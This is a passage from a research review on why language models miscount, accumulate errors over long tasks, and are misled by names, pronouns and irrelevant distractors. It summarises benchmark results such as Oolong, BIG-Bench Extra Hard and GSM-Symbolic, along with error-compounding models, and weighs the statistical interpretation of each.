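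Bertsch and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty comes from classification by putting the correct label beside every text in the synthetic part. The four models they tested gained 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer prompts. Most of the lost points must therefore come from finding the relevant texts, counting them, or not answering. This is compatible with the wrong labels that Chen and colleagues found, because a model that loses its place in a long list will write wrong labels even if it can classify every item.

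Some low scores result mostly from missing answers rather than miscounting. DeepSeek R1 gave no answer in 56.3% of the 2,400 chains of thought that the researchers examined, often because it ran out of tokens while labelling texts one by one. GPT-5.2 often declined the task. At 256,000 tokens it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. GPT-5.2 therefore scored lower overall despite being more accurate on the questions it attempted. Those questions may have been easier, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it counts better.

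Dividing up the text helps. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system in which agents can pass parts of a job to other agents. GPT-5 scored 59.2% on 199 synthetic Oolong questions when it received the full text and 81.4% with this system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.8% with the system. Sandlund trained a much smaller model to split a document among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. On 320,000-token documents it scored 47.0%, close to GPT-5.4's 47.9%. The small model still made mistakes in both classifying texts and combining the results, and these added up in longer documents.

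### When knowledge of categories gets in the way

A model needs to know about categories to count vegetables, but that knowledge can interfere with a task where categories are irrelevant. In *SetLexSem Challenge*, Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 to combine two sets of words or numbers by union (everything in either set), intersection (everything in both), difference (everything in the first but not the second) and symmetric difference (everything in exactly one). Average accuracy fell from 90% for sets of 2 members to 54% for sets of 16.

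They also built sets meant to confuse the model. One set might contain only mammals and the other only vehicles, or the program might swap half the members so that each set contained both. The meaning of the words doesn't affect the right answer, but it had a large effect on Claude Haiku, the only model they tested this way.

| Sets | All operations | Intersection only |
|---|---|---|
| One category each | 91.8% | 91.1% |
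| Random words | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Half the members swapped | 71.9% | 50.1% |

Akhbari and colleagues suggest that similar words have similar representations inside the model, and that this similarity can override the instruction. One of their swapped pairs has "grandpa" in one set and "gramps" in the other. The sets share no words, so their intersection is empty, but a model that compared meanings might report the two words as shared. Sorting the wrong answers by the words they contain would test this explanation.

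The scores for union and symmetric difference also suggest that the instruction itself was part of the problem. These operations have the same answer when two sets share no members, which should be true of nearly all the swapped sets. Claude Haiku still got 88.6% of the unions right but only 66.4% of the symmetric differences. These results are from an old, small model, so they show that such interference is possible, but not how common it is now.

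### Is a tomato a vegetable?

When objects must be classified before they are counted, the right answer depends on knowledge of the world as well as on the list. For example, a tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook. If a list contains one, two counts of the fruits are defensible, but the answer key accepts only one. This problem doesn't arise when a model counts identical letters.

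A single disputed word can cause more wrong counts than random misclassification. Suppose a generator draws 10 vegetables, with repeats allowed, from a pool of 20 that includes "tomato". At least one tomato will appear in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of lists. A model that classifies tomatoes as fruit but makes no other mistakes will be marked wrong on all of these lists, whereas the model that randomly misclassified 2% of objects was wrong on 30%. Its errors also never cancel, because they all make the count too low.

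Labels taken from real text have the same weakness. Bertsch and colleagues removed a text if GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick both disagreed with its label. This excluded at most 0.6% of any collection, including a story about the footballer Wayne Rooney labelled "World" instead of "Sports". But they kept a story about healthier food in vending machines labelled "Sci/Tech", which a reader could easily dispute. Chen and colleagues were stricter and excluded an item if any of their nine models answered it wrongly. They also dropped three whole tasks, including one on whether a sentence is active or passive, because the models agreed with the answer key too rarely.

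Filtering of this kind makes a failure on a long list easier to interpret, but it removes hard, correctly labelled items along with mislabelled ones. The remaining items therefore provide little evidence of how often models misclassify ordinary text.

Another solution is to state the rule in the prompt. Chen and colleagues specified that "womens" and "womenfolk" count as uses of "women" but "woman" does not. A researcher asking about vegetables could likewise specify that tomatoes count. This makes the correct answer clear, but the model must then follow an instruction that may conflict with its usual classification. A researcher who only wants to test tallying can more simply compare the model's total with the labels it gave the objects. A model that labels the tomato a fruit and leaves it out of the vegetable count has tallied correctly, even if the answer key includes it.

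### How the task wore out

By 2025, leading models were scoring above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to the tasks' design. Questions averaged only about 700 characters and needed few steps. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, and some tasks had shortcuts. In a task on identifying shapes from drawing commands, for example, the answer was "triangle" whenever there were three commands to draw a line.

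Kazemi and colleagues replaced every task with a harder one that tests similar skills. They kept revising each new task until two reference models, both versions of Gemini, scored below 70%. Making questions longer was not always enough. One of the original tasks asks whether an expression such as "(not True) or False" is true. A reference model could still solve longer expressions by writing a line of Python code that computed the answer. The researchers then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which the model has to judge true or false before it can evaluate the expression. As in object counting, adding a classification step made a simple calculation harder.

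The new object-counting task gives a very long list of one person's possessions and asks for the total number of objects in two classes, or the difference between the two counts. The distractors include how many of the same objects other people have. Kazemi and colleagues published models' scores on the task in early 2025, along with how often each model's answer was too high or too low when the question asked for a sum.

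| Model | Score | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.0% | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.5% | 6.0% | 15.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | 90.0% | 1.5% | 8.5% |

A model's answer could be too high because it included other people's possessions, or too low because it skipped some of the person's own. But a model can make both mistakes on the same list, and these percentages show only which mistake outweighed the other. Measuring each mistake separately would require labels for every object, including whose it is.

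The table also shows how quickly a replacement task can stop being useful for studying errors. Of all 23 tasks, this one had the largest gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers. o3-mini scored 90%, so it got only about 20 of the 200 questions wrong, too few to say much about why it fails. Its harmonic mean across the whole benchmark, which gives extra weight to low scores, was only 44.8%, so other tasks still had plenty of errors to study.

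## Why do mistakes grow with the length of a task?

A model that rarely gets any given step wrong can still fail most long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ. For a task of 50 steps, this probability is about 61% if p is 0.99 and about 95% if p is 0.999.

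Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p.

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point, which a test of single steps might miss, therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

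The formula assumes that steps are independent, that p stays the same throughout the task and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Experiments contradict all three assumptions.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives common five-letter words whole-number values from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Of seven models that answered directly, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, so its average accuracy per turn was at most 95.5%. Accuracy may be higher on the first turn partly because adding a number to zero requires no arithmetic.

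Accuracy per turn kept falling as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were right, so the longer text alone reduced their accuracy. Wrong earlier answers reduced it further. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were right, but their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

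Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, because until then the history contains no errors, so it can add mistakes to a failed run but doesn't reduce the number of perfect runs.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of words a model could handle in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, none of the models tested could add up the numbers for more than six words with at least 80% accuracy. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If steps were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But a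 model can add numbers in any order or in groups, so the task doesn't require 2,176 consecutive steps.

### A few hard steps

The error rate can also vary from step to step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studied this with two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty square, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers put the solution strategy in the prompt and asked for each move separately, showing the model only the current position.

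In Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had an error rate near zero, but in larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Different models had trouble with different moves, so how hard a move was depended partly on the model.

If mistakes are random, asking the model several times and taking a vote will remove most of them. *LEAD* reports that voting works well on the Tower of Hanoi, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used it, again with one move per prompt, to complete more than a million moves of that puzzle without a mistake. But if a model gives the same wrong move most of the time, adding votes makes that move more likely to win. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved Checkers Jumping in 100% of runs with 14 checkers of each colour, 0% with 15 and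 96% with 16. Length can't explain the failure at 15, because the puzzle with 16 is longer.

Pushkin and Abbé handled the hard moves by asking the model for the next eight moves whenever the votes disagreed. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17.

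### When a wrong result becomes right again

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, extend the simple formula to allow for recovery. Suppose a right intermediate result becomes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong one becomes right again with probability at most c. The accuracy sₙ after n steps then satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c.

As n grows, the upper limit on accuracy approaches c/(c + ε). If recovery is impossible, c is 0 and accuracy falls towards zero, as in the simple formula. For parity, where misreadings cancel out, c equals ε and the limit is one half. Most calculations are closer to the case without recovery, because a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by chance.

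In some tests, models still often recover from mistakes. Dziri and colleagues examined the written steps for multiplying four-digit numbers by two-digit ones and found that 82.3% of the right answers followed at least one wrong step. They think the models had memorised many of the products.

### Small errors in attention

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that the simple formula fits their data poorly. They argue that errors at different steps have a common source. Attention heads use fixed, learned numbers to set how much weight each token gets. If those numbers are slightly off, irrelevant tokens get a little weight at every step, and the total error grows with the amount of text. While the error is small, the model still produces the right token because its output is closer to that token than to any other, but once the error crosses a threshold, the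 model produces a wrong one.

To turn this into a formula, they consider the largest error that occurs while the model writes its answer. They treat it as a vector with q components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²c², where c is now the length of the task. The answer is right if the vector's length stays below a threshold τ. The accuracy is then

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), with r = qσ²/τ².

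Here Γ is the gamma function, and γ is the same integral taken only up to its second argument. Equivalently, a is the probability that the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables is less than q/(rc²).

The noise rate r measures the errors in attention relative to the threshold. Accuracy drops to roughly 60% when c reaches 1/√r. The parameter q is the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong, which depends on how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. A higher q makes the drop steeper.

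When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this curve, for r = 0.0001, with one that assumes independent steps and has the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Threshold formula | Independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Under the threshold formula, accuracy stays high for longer than with independent steps, then falls faster. It drops from 80% to 20% as the length grows by a factor of 2.7, compared with 7.2 for independent steps. This drop is still gradual compared with exact counting, which fails abruptly.

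Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning on. There were eight tasks:

- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a number and adding another
- choosing list entries with the largest sum, with no two adjacent
- giving the first c moves of a Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks
- adding decimal numbers
- adding decimal numbers by a prescribed procedure
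- adding binary numbers
- multiplying 7,869 by a long number

For the Tower of Hanoi, the disks' labels were shuffled so that a memorised solution would not help, and the prompt gave a rule for finding each move. According to the fitted curves, accuracy fell to about 60% after 34 moves for DeepSeek R1, 62 moves for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The formula fitted nearly every combination of task and model well. It overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists, and it failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. The researchers suspected that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt specified a single digit-by-digit procedure, Pro's results fitted the formula too.

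This is good evidence for the shape of the curve but weaker evidence for the explanation, because the experiments measured only accuracy, not attention. If the errors from different tokens were uncorrelated, the variance would grow in proportion to c instead of c², and a model with that assumption fits equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli chose c² because it gives values of q small enough to interpret as a number of plausible errors. Even then, q on the multiply-and-add task is 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro, and it's hard to see why one model would have fourteen times as many ways to go wrong on the same task.

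They also used their explanation to improve a prompt. If models attend to the wrong digits, labelling each digit with its place should help. The new multiplication prompt had the model rewrite each number as a polynomial (4,567 becomes 4x³ + 5x² + 6x + 7), multiply the polynomials and convert the result back. According to the fitted curves, Flash's accuracy fell to about 60% at 16 digits with the new prompt, up from 7 digits with the ordinary one. Pro's accuracy fell to that level at 11 digits with the ordinary prompt. However, the new prompt also split up the calculation differently and warned the model to check two of the steps carefully, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

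### Does a collapse in accuracy show a failure to reason?

Some researchers think that failures on long tasks reveal a more basic problem than accumulated slips. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every step. Partial calculations from the problems it got right had also appeared more often in its training data than those from the problems it got wrong. A model that had learned the general procedure should not depend so heavily on familiar sizes and partial calculations. The researchers concluded that such models mostly match patterns from training instead of working through a problem systematically.

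They also found that wrong values carried over from earlier steps usually outnumbered new mistakes, and took this as a sign that models can perform single steps but not combine them. That evidence is less convincing, because one early mistake in an otherwise sound calculation will make many later values wrong.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping and two other puzzles. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, even though following a procedure should be much easier than discovering one. The number of moves did not predict success across puzzles either.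 Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11.

Sinha and colleagues interpret the result with the supplied algorithm differently. In their view, the models already had a correct plan, because they followed it for many moves before going wrong, but they failed to execute it fully. Under both interpretations, the models could not reliably carry out a long procedure, and the remaining dispute is whether to call that a failure of reasoning.

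**Output limits.** Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that long solutions may not fit into a model's output. At 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with at least 12 disks, yet most models failed before 9. Lawsen acknowledged this but argued that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues found, however, that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the output limit could be reached. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled at around 8 disks.

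Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a few trials. This shows that the models could state the method, which is a standard programming exercise, but not that they could carry out all 32,767 moves themselves.

In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. They later removed them, noting that most models already failed with three pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which take up to 200 moves. It did worst with five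 pairs and a three-person boat, seemingly because very few moves are valid there, so results on this puzzle are weak evidence about the effect of length.

The dispute continues with later models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and still found steep declines, often of more than 50%, beyond a certain size. They argue that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually, so an abrupt decline suggests pattern matching. But they also note that independent mistakes would produce a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. They define the point of collapse as where accuracy falls fastest, so even a gradual decline has one.

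### How a score can create a cliff

Suppose a model gets each move of the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.999, whatever the size of the puzzle.

| Disks | Moves | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Four extra disks reduce the score from 77% to 2%, although the model is just as reliable on each move. The drop looks sudden partly because a nearly perfect solution gets no credit, and partly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a similar argument about model size in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). An ability that seems to appear suddenly in larger models may have improved gradually, but the improvement didn't show because only perfect answers counted.

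Scoring does not explain the whole collapse that Shojaee and colleagues observed. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 95% of puzzles with 5 disks, then with a constant error rate per move it would solve 66% of puzzles with 8 disks. But nearly all the solutions it tried in its chains of thought for 8 disks were wrong, so its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

Partial credit alone is not enough because one early mistake can make every later result wrong, so Sinha and colleagues also score each update on its own. If the total should be 40 but the model has 39, and it then adds 5 to get 44, the update counts as right.

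Researchers can learn more by recording where each run first goes wrong. At each step, they take the runs that are still correct and calculate what share of them fail there.

| Share of correct runs that fail at each step | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same at every step and task length | Independent slips |
| Rises during the task | Longer text, or harder later steps |
| Near zero except at a few steps | Particular hard steps |
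| Higher from the start in longer tasks | A different approach to larger tasks |

A model with a constant error rate of 1% makes its first mistake at step 100 on average, whether the task has 200 steps or 2,000, so an early first mistake is not in itself a sign of collapse. A first mistake that comes earlier in larger puzzles is a better sign. Shojaee and colleagues found one example, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The model may have approached the larger puzzle differently, such as by trying to abbreviate the solution, or it may have had trouble keeping track of more disks.

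Researchers can separate the effect of accumulated text from the difficulty of a step by starting the model from a correct position in the middle of the task. If it gets the next step right, the earlier text was probably the problem. If it makes the same mistake, as o4-mini and GPT-5.2 did on the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, a shorter prompt won't help.

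## How do names lead a model to a wrong answer?

Names play at least three roles in generated questions. They can be interchangeable labels, alternatives that a model could mistake for the answer, or surface cues that a model could use as a shortcut.

| Role of the name | Text and question | Right answer | Wrong answer to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The usual list, with Ana renamed Oluwaseun. How many people have a vegetable? | 3 | 2, if the model loses track of the person with the less common name |
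| Competitor | Ana gave her carrot to Ben while David watched. Who has the carrot? | Ben | Ana, the first name, or David, the last one |
| Surface cue | Ana has a carrot. Ana's mother has a violin. What does Ana have? | A carrot | A violin |

A name can have more than one role. In a coin-flip problem, names are only labels, but a model that writes out its steps can still recall the wrong name.

### Do the labels matter?

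If names are only labels, changing them should not affect accuracy. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* using GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems. They turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each, changing only the names, only the numbers, or both. "Names" here included foods, places and currencies. With new names, most models scored about as well as on the original problems. They did worse with new numbers, and worse still with both.

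Scores also varied from one set of 100 problems to the next. When both names and numbers changed, Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. Scores varied somewhat even when only the names changed, which concerned Mirzadeh and colleagues because they would not expect it from a student who understood the maths. But occasional slips could produce a range this wide. If a model slips independently on 20% of problems, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 problems will be about 18 points apart on average.

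The drop in average accuracy is also less certain than it first seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*) retested 20 of the 25 models on the versions with new names and numbers, allowing for differences in difficulty between templates. Only 8 models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after controlling for this, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8. But with only 100 original problems for comparison, these tests could easily miss a drop of a few points.

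Długosz and colleagues did not test the effect of changing only the names, so the original comparison is still the better evidence on names. It suggests that renaming the people in school maths problems does little harm to average accuracy, at least in models from 2024 and earlier.

### When two names compete

An average error rate can hide a few names that cause many errors. For example, GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, should complete "Nick offered a nail to" with "John" in the sentence about Nick and John. One group of templates, filled from a fixed list of names, places and objects, yields about 9 million sentences like this, few enough to run the model on all of them. GPT-2 Small preferred the giver's name to the recipient's in 1.35% of them, or more than 120,000.

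The errors cluster around particular names. The logit difference is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, so a negative value means an error. It averages about 1.8 overall, but only 0.02 when Lisa gives something to Katie. The standard deviation for that pair is about 1.2, so if the values are roughly normally distributed, the model gets about half of these sentences wrong. The average is also low, between 0.2 and 0.3, when Lisa gives something to Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay. A random test of 100 sentences would contain only one or two errors, too few to show that errors often involve Lisa.

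Larger versions of the model did much better. GPT-2 Medium made the mistake in 0.044% of the sentences and GPT-2 Large in 0.064%, and the errors formed no obvious clusters. However, these templates always mention the recipient second, so a model could also answer correctly by repeating the second name. The error rates may therefore understate how often the models get wrong who gives what to whom.

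### Repeating a pronoun or falling back on a habit

A model can confuse pronouns in much the same way as names. Because there are only a few pronouns, wrong answers are easier to sort by cause. For *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) wrote short texts that introduce a person by occupation and pronoun, add up to five sentences about someone else, and then return to the original person. In one, an accountant has eaten a big meal, so her stomach is full, and a taxpayer needs coffee because their day started early. The model must then complete "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns." The options are "his", "her", "their" and "xyr", which belongs to the newer pronoun set xe/xem/xyr.

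The tests covered 37 models with between 11 million and 70 billion parameters. Adding one sentence about another person lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Two people who did a sample of the tasks each got 99.8% right.

To find out why models failed, Gautam and colleagues first recorded which pronoun each model chose when it was given only the final sentence. Suppose a model chose "his", and the distractor's pronoun is "their". If the model wrongly answers "their" when given the full text, the error counts as repetition, and if it wrongly answers "his", the error counts as bias. "Xyr" would be neither. The researchers left out cases where the distractor's pronoun was also the model's usual choice, because the two causes can't be separated there. Repetition and bias together accounted for 74% to 93% of the remaining errors. A model that picked one of the three wrong pronouns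 at random would fall into these two categories at most 67% of the time, so the lower end of the range is only modest evidence for the explanation.

The type of error depended on the type of model. As the number of distractor sentences grew, decoders became less accurate and repeated the distractor's pronoun in a growing share of their errors, up to nearly 85%. With five distractor sentences, the largest Llama 2 model was right only 37% of the time. Encoders did worst with one distractor sentence and then partly recovered, while bias accounted for more of their errors. The encoder MosaicBERT was still right 87% of the time with five distractor sentences. But the first pronoun in the text is always the right answer, and encoders may have been better at using this pattern.

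*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses texts in which each possible cause predicts a different pronoun. For example, a text calls a technician "they" and then a customer "she", while the stereotype for technicians is "he". A weighted mix of the three predictions closely matched the probabilities that ten models gave to the pronouns, with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a version that used only the technician's stated pronoun already scored between 0.70 and 0.98.

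In German, a noun can determine the pronoun. "Die Tierärztin", a female vet, takes "sie" even if no earlier sentence has used it. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) found that seven models nearly always chose the right pronoun for masculine and feminine nouns without any context. They became much less accurate when the text mentioned someone with a different pronoun, even though the sentence they had to complete still contained a reliable cue. Between 57% and 95% of their errors repeated that person's pronoun, depending on the model and the number of distractor sentences. The models did about equally well with "er" and "sie", whereas the English models did better with "he" than "she".

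Reasoning has not solved the problem yet. Gautam (2026) reports in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* that training on maths, code and logic helps models with pronouns, but the improved models score only just above chance. Asking models without such training to think step by step makes them worse at pronouns.

### Judy and Judy's mother

Names can also mislead a model when the answer is a number. In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) generated problems like this one: Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. How many does Judy have? The shortest solution goes from Peggy (5) to Walter (7) to Judy (9). The statement about Judy's mother is a distractor that shares the name "Judy" with the question.

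The researchers asked four models for the shortest solution and recorded how often the steps included the distractor. For comparison, they used a distractor about someone with an unrelated name. They also added both kinds of distractor to 76 GSM8K problems.

| Model | GSM8K, unrelated name | GSM8K, name from the question | Generated, unrelated name | Generated, name from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
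| PaLM 2 | 18.4% | 57.9% | 10.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.2% | 69.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5% | 67.1% | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4 | 21.1% | 35.5% | 0% | about 0% |

On GSM8K, all four models used the distractor more often when it shared a name with the question. Only PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did so on the generated problems.

Moving the unrelated distractor nearer the start of the text had a large effect only on GPT-3.5 with generated problems, where the model's use of the distractor rose from 21% to 49%. On GSM8K, three of the models used the distractor in just one more problem out of 76 when it came earlier.

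Models usually avoided distractors in negative form, such as a sentence about what someone doesn't have. On generated problems, GPT-3.5 never used them, but Llama 2 used them more often than ordinary distractors. On GSM8K, the negative sentences were always about apples, bananas, grapes, pencils or books, whatever the problem was about. Models may therefore have ignored them because they were off topic rather than because they were negative.

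Models often answered correctly even when they used a distractor. A model that unnecessarily works out how many apples Judy's mother has can still go on to work out how many Walter and Judy have. When the distractor shared a name with the question, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.6% to 64.5%. In the other seven comparisons, accuracy changed by at most 7 percentage points and sometimes rose.

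Aoki and colleagues then looked at when models choose the distractor. They generated sets of 300 problems, each with a five-step solution, and gave the middle steps their own distractors. After "Peggy has 5 apples", for example, the sentences about Walter and Judy's mother both mention Peggy, but only Walter's leads to Judy. The researchers supplied the correct steps up to that point and calculated

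r = D/(D + C),

where D is the number of times the model chose the distractor next and C is the number of times it chose the correct sentence. A model that guessed between the two would have r = 0.5.

The ratio was typically above 0.5 when many steps remained and fell as fewer remained, most clearly for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the models can plan only a few steps ahead, so early in a solution they can't identify which sentence leads to Judy and rely on shortcuts such as the shared name. But the supplied solution also got longer at each step, giving the model more correct work to imitate, which could have lowered the ratio even without any planning.

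### Alice's brother

In another type of problem, the question names one person but is about someone else. For example, Alice has 4 brothers and 2 sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is 3, because Alice is also his sister. A model that counts only Alice's sisters will answer 2.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, changed only the numbers in the problem. They gave a June 2023 version of GPT-4 four variations, with 60 trials each. It was right nearly every time on one variation and almost never on another, although both required the same reasoning. Random slips can't easily explain this, because they should affect all four variations about equally.

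The control questions kept the text about Alice's family but changed what the model had to work out. In one, the model had to say how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question. Models could answer all the control questions reliably, so they could do the arithmetic and recognise that Alice is a girl, but they had difficulty counting her among her brother's sisters.

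The original problem always used the name Alice, so the experiment can't show whether the name misled the models. A version about friends instead of siblings produced similar swings in accuracy, so the swings don't require family words. Some number choices can also hide mistakes. If Alice has 3 brothers and 2 sisters, a model that repeats the number of brothers will answer 3 and be right by accident.

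Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek R1 did better, but their scores still varied a lot between equivalent versions. High scores on the original problem are now hard to interpret because models may have been trained on it. After training on problems of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B went from getting none right to doing well on all the variations.

### Distractors without names

Irrelevant remarks can also mislead models, as Mirzadeh and colleagues found by adding them to their maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65%. Providing eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem did not remove the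 effect.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses a much easier task. The prompt says, for example, that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant pieces of maths or Python code, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. With maths distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned for longer. With code, it fell to about 80%. The written reasoning often mentioned the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, apparently to use everything in the prompt.

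With five maths distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. But the prompt did not set the length of these answers, so confusion may have caused the long reasoning instead of the other way round. When Gema and colleagues did set the amount of reasoning in the prompt, R1 did not show this decline. Claude Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning in both experiments, which is better evidence that extra reasoning can lower accuracy.

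The most harmful distractors tend to resemble the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of irrelevant text to tasks from 11 datasets: random documents, unrelated chat histories, and misleading passages that a language model wrote for each task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with random documents, 19.6% with chat histories and 38.3% with misleading passages. The misleading passages also lowered the other six models' scores the most.

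The largest reported drop, 80.6% for a small version of DeepSeek R1, depends partly on how Lee and colleagues averaged the scores. They used the harmonic mean, which weights very low scores heavily, and this model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its overall drop is about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop with misleading passages is about 29%. Both drops are still large, and neither depends on a shared name.

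### How to test whether a name is responsible

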